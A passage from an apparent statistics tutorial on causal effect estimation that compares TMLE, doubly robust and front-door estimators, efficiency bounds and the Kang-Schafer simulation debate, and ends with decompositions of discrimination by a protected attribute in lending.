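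Targeted maximum likelihood estimation (TMLE) does the same for any outcome model, including a machine learning one. Mark van der Laan and Daniel Rubin (not the Donald Rubin of potential outcomes) gave it its general form in 2006. For a yes-or-no outcome, the analyst shifts the predictions on the log-odds scale:

logit μ̂₁*(X) = logit μ̂₁(X) + ε₁ / ê(X)

The number ε₁ comes from a logistic regression of Y on 1/ê(X) among treated people, with the original prediction as a fixed starting point. The number ε₀ comes from the same regression among untreated people, with 1 − ê(X) in place of ê(X). The analyst then averages the difference between the updated predictions, as in ordinary outcome regression.

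When the outcome model ignores jobs but the propensity scores are correct, the update changes the predicted approval rate with a clean record from 0.741 for everyone to 0.724 for applicants with steady jobs and 0.714 for the rest. The update targets the average over all applicants, which is now exactly 0.72, and leaves the rest of the model mostly unchanged. The predictions for individuals are therefore still poor, since the true rates are 0.80 and 0.60.

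TMLE is also doubly robust, and in large samples it normally has the same precision as AIPW. Unlike AIPW, it always keeps estimated approval rates between 0 and 1. In a file of 100 applicants, one approved applicant with a clean record, a predicted approval chance of 0.5 and a propensity score of 0.01 adds 0.5/0.01/100 = 0.5 to the AIPW estimate of the approval rate, which could push it above 1. TMLE avoids this, but its estimate may still depend heavily on that applicant.

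### Effects identified from a graph

AIPW estimates the back-door formula, but the same construction works for other formulas that a causal graph can yield. In the credit course example, the files omit diligence, and the front-door formula identifies the effect through the score band M. Write μ̂(m, t) for the predicted approval rate, q̂(m | t) for the predicted chance of each band, and p̂(t) for the share of applicants with course status t. Let ĥ(m) = Σ_t′ μ̂(m, t′) p̂(t′). The doubly robust estimate of the approval rate under do(T = t) is the average over applicants of

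Σ_m μ̂(m, T) q̂(m | t)

+ { q̂(M | t) / q̂(M | T) } × { Y − μ̂(M, T) }

+ { 1(T = t) / p̂(t) } × { ĥ(M) − Σ_m ĥ(m) q̂(m | t) }

where 1(T = t) equals 1 for applicants with course status t and 0 for others. The first line is a regression prediction. The second corrects it with weighted residuals from the lender's decisions, and the third with weighted residuals from the score bands.

| Mistake | Front-door formula with fitted models | Doubly robust version |
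|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| Approval model ignores the course | 0.435 | 0.32 |
| Score band model ignores the course | 0 | 0.32 |

This is where the three techniques meet. The structural causal model supplies the formula, and regression and weighting estimate it together.

Bhattacharya, Nabi and Shpitser (2020), in *Semiparametric Inference For Causal Effects In Graphical Models With Hidden Variables*, derive such estimators automatically for a large class of graphs. They require that no chain of hidden common causes connects the treatment to a variable it directly affects, a condition they call primal fixability. Both the back-door and front-door cases satisfy it. The course example does too, because diligence connects the course to the decision, but the course directly affects only the score band. The condition would fail if the lender also rewarded the course certificate, or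 if diligence also affected the score.

Jung, Tian and Bareinboim (2021), in *Estimating Identifiable Causal Effects through Double Machine Learning*, extend doubly robust estimation to any effect that the graph identifies. Their algorithm rewrites the effect as sums, products and ratios of adjustment formulas. Each formula has a known doubly robust correction, and the algorithm combines these corrections into one using rules like the product and quotient rules of calculus.

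One of their examples is the effect of cardiac output, A, on blood pressure, Y. A stress hormone, W, affects heart rate, R, which affects cardiac output. W also shares one hidden cause with A and another with Y. Adjusting for W or R opens a path through both hidden causes, and adjusting for neither leaves A ← R ← W open to the hidden cause of Y, so no adjustment set works. But the effect is identifiable as a ratio:

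P(y | do(a)) = Σ_w P(a, y | r, w) P(w) / Σ_w P(a | r, w) P(w)

The numerator and denominator are both back-door formulas for setting heart rate to r that adjust for the hormone. The estimator is consistent if the model of heart rate given the hormone is correct, or if the models of P(a, y | r, w) and P(a | r, w) are both correct. The error is again made up of products, so Jung, Tian and Bareinboim can use machine learning with cross-fitting. Their theory assumes discrete variables and probabilities bounded away from zero. A later paper, *Unified Covariate Adjustment for Causal Inference*, aims to make such estimators practical for larger problems and covers the effect on the treated.

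### What no combination repairs

Double robustness protects against a badly specified model, but not against a missing confounder. If the lender loses the jobs column, the best possible outcome model predicts 0.741 and 0.388, and the best possible propensity score is 0.68 for everyone. Both models are correct for the variables in the file, but the doubly robust estimate is still biased, at 0.354. Hartman and colleagues likewise distinguish omitting a necessary variable from using the wrong functional form.

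A wrong graph causes the same problem. If employers check credit records before hiring, the true effect in the loan data is 0.354, but a doubly robust estimator that adjusts for jobs gives 0.22, however well both models fit. Jung, Tian and Bareinboim (2021), in *Estimating Identifiable Causal Effects on Markov Equivalence Class through Double Machine Learning*, study estimation when the analyst knows only a set of graphs that the data cannot distinguish. This helps when all the graphs in the set imply the same effect, but the six graphs that fit the loan data imply different effects.

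The correction also cannot make up for a lack of overlap, because it needs residuals. For the lender with five income bands, nobody in bands 4 and 5 has a blemished record, so there are no residuals to correct the straight line's predictions there. In bands 1 to 3 the residuals cancel, so the doubly robust estimate is 0.25, the same as from the line alone, while the true effect is 0.33.

Poor overlap can even make the combination worse than its parts. In *Demystify Doubly-Robust Estimation* (2026), Yang, Thomas and Li write the error in a sample of N people as

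(1/N) Σᵢ { Aᵢ − ê(Xᵢ) } × { [Yᵢ(1) − μ̂₁(Xᵢ)] / ê(Xᵢ) + [Yᵢ(0) − μ̂₀(Xᵢ)] / [1 − ê(Xᵢ)] }

When a propensity score is close to 0 or 1, the correction can divide a prediction error by a very small number, and the outcome model tends to predict worst in those regions. In their simulations, a doubly robust estimator with poor overlap and a wrong outcome model often had larger errors than regression or weighting alone. They rightly add that an analyst who knows the correct outcome model does not need the correction. However, analysts rarely know that model, and the correction does little harm when overlap is good.

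Yang and colleagues recommend checking overlap first and, if it is poor, changing the population being studied. They compared two operations for uterine fibroids in 1,060 patients, many of whom had propensity scores near 0 or 1. The doubly robust estimate favored hysterectomy by 4.9 points on a quality-of-life scale, compared with 3.8 from outcome regression. After they excluded patients with scores below 0.1 or above 0.9, the doubly robust estimate was 3.7. The intervals overlap heavily, and the trimmed estimate applies only to patients for whom either operation was a realistic choice.

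## Bias and variance compared

In the loan data, outcome regression, weighting, the structural causal model and the doubly robust estimator all give an effect of 0.22 with a standard error of 0.033. This is the lowest standard error that any method can reach in large samples without assuming a form for the outcome or the propensity score. The methods differ when the analyst has to use models that might be wrong, or adds assumptions to gain precision.

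### The efficiency bound

Hahn (1998), in *On the Role of the Propensity Score in Efficient Semiparametric Estimation*, worked out this limit, which statisticians call the semiparametric efficiency bound. For the ATE and a sample of n people, the lowest possible variance is V/n, where

V = E[ σ₁²(X)/e(X) + σ₀²(X)/{1 − e(X)} + {τ(X) − τ}² ]

Here σ₁²(X) and σ₀²(X) are the variances of Y(1) and Y(0) among people with covariates X, τ(X) is the average effect among those people, and τ is the ATE.

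The term σ₁²(X)/e(X) reflects how hard it is to estimate the mean of Y(1). It is large if outcomes under treatment are hard to predict from X, or if few people with covariates X are treated. The term with σ₀²(X) does the same for Y(0). The last term, {τ(X) − τ}², arises because a sample's mix of covariates differs from the population's. If a sample contains too many applicants with steady jobs, for whom the record matters least, the estimate will be too low even if the estimated effect within each group is exactly right.

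| Term | Steady job | No steady job | Average over all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ₁²/e | 0.16/0.8 = 0.20 | 0.24/0.5 = 0.48 | 0.312 |
| σ₀²/(1 − e) | 0.21/0.2 = 1.05 | 0.16/0.5 = 0.32 | 0.758 |
| (τ(X) − τ)² | 0.014 | 0.032 | 0.022 |

The averages add up to 1.092, and √(1.092/1,000) = 0.033. More than half of the total comes from the 120 applicants with a steady job and a blemished record, because each counts five times.

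Poor overlap raises the bound quickly. If 98% of applicants with steady jobs had clean records, instead of 80%, the entry of 1.05 would become 10.5 and the lowest possible standard error would be 0.082. Tan (2007), in *Comment*, one of four replies to a simulation study discussed below, stresses that poor overlap affects both regression and weighting, though it is easier to see with weighting.

### Why estimated scores beat known ones

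Even if the analyst knows that the true propensity scores are 0.8 and 0.5, using them is worse than estimating the scores from 1,000 applicants.

| Estimator | Bias | Standard error | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnormalized weighting, known scores | 0 | 0.057 | 0.057 |
| Normalized weighting, known scores | 0 | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| Weighting with estimated scores, saturated regression, structural model or doubly robust | 0 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
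| Additive regression | 0.033 | 0.033 | 0.046 |
| Raw gap | 0.134 | 0.032 | 0.137 |

Chance imbalances explain the difference. In one possible sample, 130 of the 600 applicants with steady jobs have blemished records, instead of 120, while the approval rates in all four cells stay the same. The known score gives each of the 130 a weight of 5, so they represent 650 people instead of the actual 600, and the unnormalized estimate falls to 0.175. Normalizing the weights corrects most of this error and gives 0.209. The estimated score gives each of the 130 a weight of 600/130, or about 4.6, so they represent exactly 600 people, and the estimate is 0.22.

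Hirano, Imbens and Ridder (2003), in *Efficient Estimation of Average Treatment Effects Using the Estimated Propensity Score*, proved that weighting by a sufficiently flexible estimate of the score reaches the efficiency bound. Their illustration has one yes-or-no covariate and a known score of 1/2 for everyone, as in an experiment that assigns treatment by coin flip. For the mean of Y(1), n times the variance is then

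2 × E[Var(Y(1) | X)] + Var(E[Y(1) | X]) with estimated scores

and the known scores add E[ E[Y(1) | X]² ] to it. With the loan example's approval rates and 1,000 applicants, the standard error of the approval rate with a clean record is 0.020 with estimated scores and 0.030 with known ones. The added term depends on the level of the outcome, so it is larger for a lender that approves nearly everyone than for one that refuses nearly everyone.

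Hirano and colleagues explain the gain in terms of information. The known score gives the expected share of treated people in each job group. Weighting by the estimated score corrects for the sample's departure from that share, which weighting by the known score does not do.

This is consistent with Hahn's result that knowing the score lowers the variance bound for the ATT but not for the ATE. The ATT depends on the job mix of applicants with clean records, and an analyst who knows the scores can estimate that mix from all 1,000 applicants instead of only the 680 with clean records. In the loan data, this reduces the lowest possible standard error only from 0.0352 to 0.0350.

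### Buying precision with an assumption

The additive regression assumes that a clean record has the same effect on everyone. Its standard error is 0.0326, slightly smaller than the saturated estimators' 0.0330, but it has a bias of 0.033, so its 95% interval contains the ATE only about 83% of the time. With 100,000 applicants, the bias would be ten times the standard error.

Accepting possible bias in return for lower variance is more attractive when overlap is poor and the additive assumption holds. Suppose again that 98% of applicants with steady jobs have clean records, so only 12 of the 600 do not. Suppose also that a clean record raises the approval rate by 0.20 in both groups, from 0.60 to 0.80 with a steady job and from 0.30 to 0.50 without one. The efficiency bound then gives a standard error of 0.088, while the additive regression has a standard error of 0.045 because it estimates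 the effect mostly from the 400 applicants without steady jobs and applies it to everyone else.

This does not contradict Hahn, because the bound covers estimators that make no such assumption. But we can hardly test the assumption with only 12 people in the cell that matters. If the effects were 0.10 and 0.40, as in the original table, the additive regression would estimate 0.37 instead of 0.22.

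Tan argues that a statistician who could have either a correct outcome model or a correct propensity score model, but not both, should choose the outcome model. Regression with a correct and efficiently fitted outcome model has a variance at or below the semiparametric variance bound. Weighting with a correct score model has a variance at or above it, even after the analyst adds an outcome model to make the estimator doubly robust. Tan therefore calls regression aggressive and weighting conservative. As the models become more flexible, the variance of regression rises toward the bound and that of augmented weighting falls toward it. He adds that the comparison has only "phantom significance", because every model is wrong when there are many covariates.

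A doubly robust estimator reaches the bound when both models are correct, and it can do even better when the score model is wrong. *Doubly robust estimation of average treatment effect revisited* (2020) gives an example. The lender with 12 such applicants is another, though only because the outcome model is correct. If the score model ignores jobs, the correction is zero and the doubly robust estimate equals that of the additive regression, with a standard error of 0.045.

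### When a fuller graph helps

A structural causal model improves precision when arrows missing from its graph restrict the data. The loan graph has an arrow between every pair of variables, so it imposes no restriction, and the fitted model is no more precise than the table of approval rates.

Now suppose a lender offers the free credit course to half of 1,000 applicants by coin flip, so that diligence no longer affects who takes it. As before, the course raises the chance of a high score band from 0.1 to 0.9. A high band raises the chance of approval from 0.35 to 0.75, and the course has no other effect on the decision. The approval rates are 0.71 with the course and 0.39 without it. The difference is 0.32, with a standard error of 0.030.

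An analyst who trusts the graph can instead multiply the course's effect on the band by the band's effect on approval, 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. The standard error of this product is 0.024, as if the lender had enrolled about 500 more applicants. The estimate is more precise because it pools applicants in the same band, who all have the same chance of approval, whether or not they took the course, if the course has no direct effect on the decision.

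The restriction has to be true. If a course certificate adds 0.05 to the chance of approval, the true effect is 0.37 but the product is about 0.35. The product's RMSE is then 0.030, slightly worse than the 0.029 of a plain comparison, and more data would widen the difference. An analyst can look for a direct effect by comparing approval rates within each band, but with 1,000 applicants that comparison has a standard error of about 0.05, as large as the effect.

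A graph can also improve precision by showing which covariates to adjust for, as the optimal adjustment sets of Henckel and colleagues do.

### Two slightly wrong models

These calculations assume that at least one model is correct. In *Demystifying Double Robustness*, Kang and Schafer (2007) tested what happens when both models are somewhat wrong, which is probably the usual situation. They estimated the mean of an outcome that was missing for half the sample, which is equivalent to estimating the mean of Y(1) when half the people are untreated.

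They drew four independent standard normal variables, Z₁ to Z₄, for each person and set

Y = 210 + 27.4Z₁ + 13.7(Z₂ + Z₃ + Z₄) + noise

logit e = −Z₁ + 0.5Z₂ − 0.25Z₃ − 0.1Z₄

The true mean is 210, but the mean of the observed outcomes is about 200. The imagined analyst sees only four distorted versions of the Z variables, such as exp(Z₁/2) and (Z₂ + Z₄ + 20)². She fits a linear regression for the outcome and a logistic regression for the propensity score. Both models are wrong but appear to fit well. In one sample, the outcome model explained 81% of the variance, and its predictions had a correlation of about 0.9 with those of the correct model.

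The table gives the RMSE over 1,000 samples of 1,000 people each. The weighting estimator uses normalized weights, and the doubly robust estimator is the basic one, which adds weighted residuals to a regression estimate.

| Models | Regression | Weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both correct | 1.17 | 1.81 | 1.17 |
| Outcome model wrong | 1.72 | 1.81 | 1.75 |
| Score model wrong | 1.17 | 12.10 | 1.49 |
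| Both wrong | 1.72 | 12.10 | 157.21 |

The middle rows are consistent with double robustness. In the last row, the doubly robust estimator does far worse than making no adjustment, which would give an error of about 10. The estimator also got worse with more data, as its RMSE was much smaller, 12.96, in samples of 200.

The cause is again extreme weights, which magnify small errors in the propensity scores. Outcome regression averages predictions for 1,000 people, so an error in one person's prediction has little effect on the estimate.

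Regression's bias of −0.84 is 56% of its standard deviation, enough to make its confidence intervals unreliable. Kang and Schafer also tried other doubly robust estimators, none of which beat plain regression. A regression fitted with inverse probability weights had an RMSE of 3.33, a regression with indicators for five score groups had 2.10, and a regression with 1/ê(X) as an extra covariate had about 230,000. They concluded that, in some settings at least, two wrong models are not better than one.

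### Was the example fair?

Robins, Sued and colleagues (2007), in *Comment*, objected that the example suited regression, "whether due to unusual luck or to 'cherry-picking'". They repeated the simulation and traced much of the doubly robust estimator's error to two of the 1,000 samples, in which it estimated the mean as −2,213 and −175. Each of those two samples contained one person with a very large estimated weight. In the worse case, the weight should have been 39, but the fitted model estimated it as 17,068. Removing the two samples lowered the estimator's standard deviation from 83 to 30.

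They then reversed the roles of the two groups, so that the analyst saw outcomes only for the people whose outcomes had been missing before. Nothing else about the population changed. These are the RMSEs with both models wrong and 1,000 people per sample:

| Estimator | Original | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Regression | 1.7 | 5.2 |
| Unnormalized weighting | 204 | 2.5 |
| Normalized weighting | 11.5 | 4.0 |
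| Basic doubly robust | 84 | 3.4 |
| Doubly robust, weighted regression | 3.3 | 3.1 |

The ranking almost reverses, with regression going from best to worst and unnormalized weighting from worst to best. An analyst estimating an ATE needs the means of both Y(1) and Y(0), so she could face both situations in the same dataset. The weighted regression is never the best, but it is the only one of the five with an RMSE below 4 in both columns. This seems a good reason to prefer it to the basic version.

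The basic doubly robust estimator's RMSE was 84 in this simulation and 157.21 in Kang and Schafer's, although the design was the same. A few extreme samples dominate the RMSE, and Robins and colleagues warn that 1,000 samples are too few to estimate it reliably. Kang and Schafer's result is therefore evidence that the estimator can fail badly, but not a reliable estimate of the size of its error.

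Robins and colleagues conclude that no single estimate is adequate when the weights vary this much. They suggest fitting several score models and several outcome models, then calculating a doubly robust estimate for every pair. If one of the score models is correct, the estimates that use it should agree across all the outcome models, apart from sampling error. They also favor estimators that, like TMLE, keep an estimated approval rate between 0 and 1.

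Tsiatis and Davidian (2007), in *Comment*, also point out that outcomes in the original simulation were missing in a region where the regression happened to extrapolate well, and that one could just as easily construct an example where it extrapolates badly. They propose using regression predictions for people with very small propensity scores and a weighting or doubly robust formula for everyone else. This limits the effect of extreme weights but still relies on extrapolation for people with small scores.

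In *Rejoinder* (2007), Kang and Schafer denied choosing the example to favor regression. They had modeled it on a study of dieting among adolescents and had expected the doubly robust methods to do better. They also showed that regression's success was rather fragile, because it depended on errors that nearly canceled among the people with missing outcomes. The linear model predicted too little in the middle of the range and too much at the extremes.

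In the reversed simulation the errors did not cancel, but plotting the residuals against the estimated scores would have revealed the problem, because they showed a clear pattern among the people with observed outcomes. Kang and Schafer cut the regression's RMSE from 5.2 to 2.8 by adding a flexible function of the score to it, without weighting by the score. Every doubly robust estimator that Robins and colleagues had tried was slightly worse.

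A regression can fit the observed outcomes well and still give inaccurate estimates. Tan changed one of the distorted covariates to contain Z₃ instead of Z₂. The regression then explained 97% of the variance in the observed outcomes in one sample, but its RMSE over 1,000 samples was 2.67, up from 1.75 in his run of the original design.

Neither side found an estimator that was best in both directions, so I think these exchanges are more useful for learning how to look for problems than for choosing an estimator.

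### Overlap decides how much protection is left

Yang and colleagues varied overlap. They generated 10,000 datasets of 500 people with six covariates, a treatment effect of 1 for everyone and about 40% treated. Practically no one had a propensity score outside 0.05 to 0.95 under good overlap, compared with 36% under poor overlap. A wrong model replaced one covariate with its square. The table gives the RMSE.

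| Overlap | Wrong model | Regression | Weighting | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | None | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Good | Score | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Good | Outcome | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| Good | Both | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.36 |
| Poor | None | 0.14 | 1.04 | 0.47 |
| Poor | Score | 0.14 | 1.22 | 0.24 |
| Poor | Outcome | 1.09 | 1.04 | 2.11 |
| Poor | Both | 1.09 | 1.22 | 1.07 |

With good overlap, the doubly robust estimator has an RMSE 0.01 higher than outcome regression when the outcome model is right and 0.26 lower when that model is wrong. With poor overlap, it no longer protects against a wrong outcome model, and its RMSE is 2.11 even though the propensity score model is correct.

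In that row, regression's error of 1.09 is almost all bias (−1.08), so a larger sample would not help. The doubly robust estimator has a bias of only −0.07, and its error comes from very large variation between samples. A larger sample would reduce that error, but an estimate from a single dataset of 500 people could still be far from the true effect.

The estimator also does better when both models are wrong than when only the outcome model is wrong. The wrong score model produces less extreme weights, which amplify the outcome model's errors less. This reduces the variance, but the bias grows to −0.98.

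Dropping people with propensity scores outside 0.05 to 0.95 lowered the doubly robust estimator's RMSE from 2.11 to 0.19. This overstates the benefit of trimming, because the simulated effect was the same for everyone, so changing the population did not change the average effect.

### Assumptions and warning signs

The table assumes consistency throughout. An analyst using a structural causal model needs to assume ignorability only for covariate adjustment, because other formulas, such as the front-door formula, rely on different features of the graph.

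| Technique | Assumptions | Source of bias | Source of variance | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome regression | Ignorability, overlap, correct outcome model | Wrong functional form, especially where the model extrapolates | Unpredictable outcomes and small groups | The estimate changes with the functional form, or residuals vary with the score |
| Propensity score weighting | Ignorability, overlap, correct score model | Covariates that remain unbalanced | A few very large weights | Scores near 0 or 1, or a small effective sample size |
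| Structural causal model | Correct graph, overlap, correctly fitted equations | A missing arrow or an omitted common cause | Sampling error in every fitted equation | Plausible graphs give different effects, or the data contradict an independence that the graph implies |
| Doubly robust estimator | Ignorability, overlap, at least one correct model | Errors in both models | Large weights on large residuals | The estimate is far from the regression estimate, or changes a lot after trimming |

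## Estimating the effect of a protected attribute

Race and sex can affect a lender's decision directly, or through mediators such as education, job and credit record. Analysts therefore try to work out how much of a gap between groups comes through each path. (This presupposes that race can be a cause, which some statisticians deny.)

### Direct, indirect and spurious effects

Suppose a lender has 500 applicants from an advantaged group, s+, and 500 from a disadvantaged group, s−.

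| Group | Share with good credit | Approval rate, good credit | Approval rate, other credit | Overall approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s+ | 70% | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| s− | 40% | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.42 |

The gap is 0.26. Group membership affects credit, both affect the decision, and for now there are no confounders. Let M = 1 if an applicant has good credit, let M(s) be the credit record she would have as a member of group s, and let Y(s, m) be the decision she would get as a member of s with record m. Three effects compare the groups:

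Total effect = E[Y(s+)] − E[Y(s−)]

Natural direct effect = E[Y(s+, M(s−))] − E[Y(s−)]

Natural indirect effect = E[Y(s−, M(s+))] − E[Y(s−)]

The total effect here is the whole 0.26. For the natural direct effect, the lender treats everyone as a member of s+, but each applicant keeps the credit record she would have had in s−. The approval rate is then 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.40 = 0.56, so the direct effect is 0.56 − 0.42 = 0.14. A controlled direct effect, like the one Knox and colleagues defined for police stops, instead fixes the same credit record for everyone. It is 0.20 if everyone has good credit and 0.10 if nobody does.

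The natural indirect effect uses a hypothetical case in which the lender treats all applicants as members of s−, but they have the credit records of s+. The approval rate in this case is 0.7 × 0.60 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.51, so the indirect effect is 0.09.

These two effects add up to 0.23, not 0.26. Good credit raises the chance of approval by 0.40 in s+ but only 0.30 in s−, and it is 30 percentage points more common in s+. The missing 0.03 is the product of these two differences, 0.10 × 0.30. To get parts that add up to 0.26, we can change one thing at a time. If the lender's treatment changes first and credit second, the approval rate goes from 0.42 to 0.56 to 0.68, which gives a direct part of 0.14 and an indirect part of 0.12. In the other order, it goes from 0.42 to 0.51 to 0.68, which gives an indirect part of 0.09 and a direct part of 0.17. The direct part is larger in the second order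 because it averages over the credit mix of s+, and the lender's treatment of the two groups differs most for people with good credit.

With confounders, the gap also has a spurious part, which is the gap minus the total effect. Suppose 60% of s+ and 40% of s− live near a branch, for historical reasons unrelated to the applicants' own lives, and the lender approves people near a branch 10 percentage points more often. That alone would add 0.02 to the gap. The name "spurious" is misleading because this part of the gap can still do harm. For example, a lender that refuses applicants from certain zip codes can exclude a minority without considering race.

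Discrimination can also be present when the total effect is zero. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) gives an example in which women at a startup perform better than men, which should earn them one more unit of salary, but the executive who sets salaries pays men one unit more for equal performance. Men and women get the same average pay, even though the direct effect favors men by one unit.

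### The direct effect by three techniques

Economists have long used regression to split wage gaps this way. The method is the Kitagawa-Oaxaca-Blinder decomposition, after a 1955 paper by Kitagawa and two from 1973 by Oaxaca and Blinder. The analyst fits a separate regression in each group:

s+: approval rate = 0.40 + 0.40M

s−: approval rate = 0.30 + 0.30M

The gap then splits into a part due to different credit and a part due to different equations:

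0.26 = 0.40 × (0.7 − 0.4) + {(0.40 − 0.30) + (0.40 − 0.30) × 0.4} = 0.12 + 0.14

Economists call the first part explained and the second unexplained. In a study of pay, the characteristics would include education, experience and occupation.

Weighting gives s+ the same credit mix as s−. Each s+ applicant with good credit gets a weight of 0.4/0.7 = 0.571, and each of the others gets 0.6/0.3 = 2. The 350 people with good credit then count as 200, and the other 150 count as 300. The weighted approval rate is (200 × 0.80 + 300 × 0.40)/500 = 0.56, and subtracting the s− approval rate of 0.42 gives 0.14. Because the groups are equally large, the weights 0.571 and 2 are also the odds of being in s− given the credit record, 200/350 and 300/150.

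With a structural causal model, the analyst combines the lender's equation for s+ with the credit equation for s−. The result is the mediation formula:

Natural direct effect = Σ_m { E[Y | s+, m] − E[Y | s−, m] } × P(m | s−)

= 0.20 × 0.4 + 0.10 × 0.6 = 0.14

If there are confounders X, the analyst uses the same formula within each level of X and averages the results over P(x), as Berarducci, Rossetto and colleagues (2026) describe in *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting*.

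The mediation formula is hard to use with twenty mediators, because P(m | s−, x) is then a joint distribution over twenty variables. *Causal Fairness for Survival Analysis* (Plečko, 2026) gives an estimator that avoids modeling this distribution. In the loan example, the analyst predicts every applicant's outcome as if they belonged to s+ and weights the prediction by P(s− | m)/P(s−), which is 0.727 for applicants with good credit and 1.333 for those without. The weighted average over all 1,000 applicants is again 0.56. The estimator requires only an outcome model and a model of group membership.

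In *Causal Discrimination Discovery Through Propensity Score Analysis* (2016), Qureshi, Kamiran and colleagues use weights like these to look for discrimination. Among people similar to the person under study, they weight each member of the unprotected group by the odds of belonging to the protected group. They then fit a regression tree to describe the kinds of people for whom the remaining difference between the groups is large.

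Khademi, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making*, call decisions fair on average if the ATE of the protected attribute is zero, and fair to a protected group if the ATT is zero. They estimated the ATE by weighting and the ATT by matching, using US census data on income by gender and New York police stops by race. Their conclusions about discrimination often agreed with those of other studies, but the ATT sometimes led to a different conclusion from the ATE. This can happen whenever the effect varies from person to person. For example, if a lender penalized s− applicants with good credit and favored those without it, the effect could average zero over everyone but be clearly nonzero within s−.

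Both papers treat the features they balance as confounders. Qureshi and colleagues give the example of qualifications in a study of sex and hiring. But if sex affects who obtains the qualifications, then qualifications are a mediator, and balancing them gives a direct effect rather than the total effect that the definitions of fairness suggest.

### Assumptions for a causal reading

As arithmetic, the split into 0.12 and 0.14 is a correct description of the data. To call 0.14 an effect of group membership, the analyst also needs consistency, overlap and three assumptions about hidden causes:

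1. Given the covariates, group membership has no unmeasured common cause with credit or with the decision.
2. Given group membership and the covariates, credit and the decision have no unmeasured common cause.
3. Given the covariates, Y(s+, m) is independent of M(s−).

The second assumption would fail if savings improved credit records and the lender also looked at bank balances. Even random assignment to groups would not rule this out, because it would not randomize credit records.

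The third is the cross-world assumption. It links the decision an applicant would get as a member of s+ to the credit record she would have as a member of s−, and nobody is ever in both groups. To see how it can fail, suppose applicants are of two equally common types that the files don't record. In s−, 60% of the first type and 20% of the second have good credit. In s+, type has no effect on credit, but among people with good credit the lender approves everyone of the first type and 60% of the second. Type has no other effects.

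Every number in the table of applicants stays the same. Type never affects both credit and approval within the same group, so it is not a confounder. We would find nothing unusual in an experiment that assigned both group and credit at random. But the people most likely to have good credit in s− are also those whose chance of approval would rise most with good credit in s+. The true natural direct effect is therefore 0.18, while all three techniques still give 0.14.

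A structural causal model excludes such types by assuming that the unobserved inputs to credit and to the decision are independent. An analyst who does not want to assume this can change the estimand, so that each applicant gets a record drawn at random from those of s− instead of the one she would have had under s−. The effect is then 0.14 with or without the two types, and the estimand no longer requires the same applicant to have two values of the attribute at once. This version seems sufficient for a claim about how a group is treated.

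### Reference outcomes

The approval rate for s− applicants would rise by 0.14 if the lender treated them like s+ applicants with the same credit, and the rate for s+ applicants would fall by 0.17 if it treated them like s− applicants with the same credit. Every decomposition requires a choice between two such numbers. Economists call this choosing a reference outcome, which is the outcome people would get if the lender valued credit the same way for everyone.

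In *Double Machine Learning for Inequality Decompositions*, Emmanuel Flachaire and Bertille Picard show that the main proposals all have one form:

Y_w = w × Y(s+) + (1 − w) × Y(s−)

Here Y(s+) and Y(s−) are the decisions on an applicant who keeps her actual credit record, and the weight w may depend on that record. The unexplained part is

E[(1 − w)τ | s+] + E[wτ | s−]

where τ is the difference between the groups at a given credit record, 0.20 or 0.10 in the example.

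| Reference outcome | w | Unexplained | Explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment of s− | 0 | 0.170 | 0.090 |
| Treatment of s+ | 1 | 0.140 | 0.120 |
| Equal mixture (Reimers), or mixture by group size (Cotton) | 0.5 | 0.155 | 0.105 |
| Mixture by each group's share at that credit record (Neumark) | 0.636 or 0.333 | 0.142 | 0.118 |

The proposals by Reimers and Cotton coincide here only because the groups are equally large. In Neumark's proposal, w is the propensity score for being in s+. His proposal comes from a model in which employers both penalize one group and favor the other, so the fair wage lies between the two groups' wages.

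The reference also determines which estimator to use with machine learning. If w is constant, the doubly robust formula needs a separate outcome model for each group. The formula for Neumark's reference needs one pooled model that omits group membership. Each formula is Neyman orthogonal, as double machine learning requires, only when used with its own kind of reference. In simulations, confidence intervals missed the true value more often when the formula and reference did not match.

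The estimate also requires overlap. With w = 1, every s− applicant needs comparable people in s+, but not the reverse. Even this weaker condition can fail. Flachaire and Picard cite a study of 1.7 million Swiss employees in which 55% of women in the private sector had no comparable man on the ten variables that best explain men's pay. Dropping people without counterparts amounts to assuming that their unexplained gap is zero.

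Neumark's reference avoids the problem because its estimators never divide by a propensity score, and where one group is rare, the reference is close to the other group's outcome. But if the difference in treatment is τ for everyone, the unexplained part is only τ × (1 − R²), where R² measures how well the characteristics predict group membership. R² is 0.09 in the loan example, but if a more detailed loan file raised it to 0.9, a uniform penalty of 0.14 would appear as 0.014. Similarly, adding hair length to a study of the gender pay gap would shrink the unexplained part even if no employer cared about hair. When the penalty varies between people, Neumark's unexplained part can instead be larger than those for w = 0 and w = 1, so shrinkage alone is not a reason to reject Neumark's reference.

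For a complaint of discrimination against s−, w = 1 is usually the natural reference, because the complaint is that the lender would have treated the same applicants better if they had been members of s+.

### The standard fairness model

Plečko and Bareinboim offer a template, the standard fairness model, for analysts who cannot draw a full causal graph. It has four types of variables: the protected attribute S, the outcome Y, covariates X that S does not affect, and mediators M that it may affect. The attribute can affect the outcome directly and through the mediators. It may also be associated with the covariates for reasons the model does not specify, such as where different groups settled generations ago.

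The analyst has to put every variable in the right group and assume that no two groups share hidden common causes, except S and X, which may. The analyst can leave out the arrows within X and within M, because Plečko and Bareinboim prove that these do not change the average effects.

The whole decomposition uses one formula:

A(s₁, s₂, s₃) = Σₓ Σ_m E[Y | s₁, x, m] × P(m | s₂, x) × P(x | s₃)

A(s₁, s₂, s₃) is the average outcome if decision makers treat people as members of group s₁, their mediators arise as they would in group s₂, and their covariates are those of group s₃. The gap between groups s+ and s− is A(s+, s+, s+) − A(s−, s−, s−). Changing s₁ first gives the direct part of this gap, changing s₂ next gives the indirect part, and changing s₃ last gives the spurious part. The estimator for many mediators comes from a paper that applies this formula at each point after patients enter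 intensive care to show how a racial gap in survival develops.

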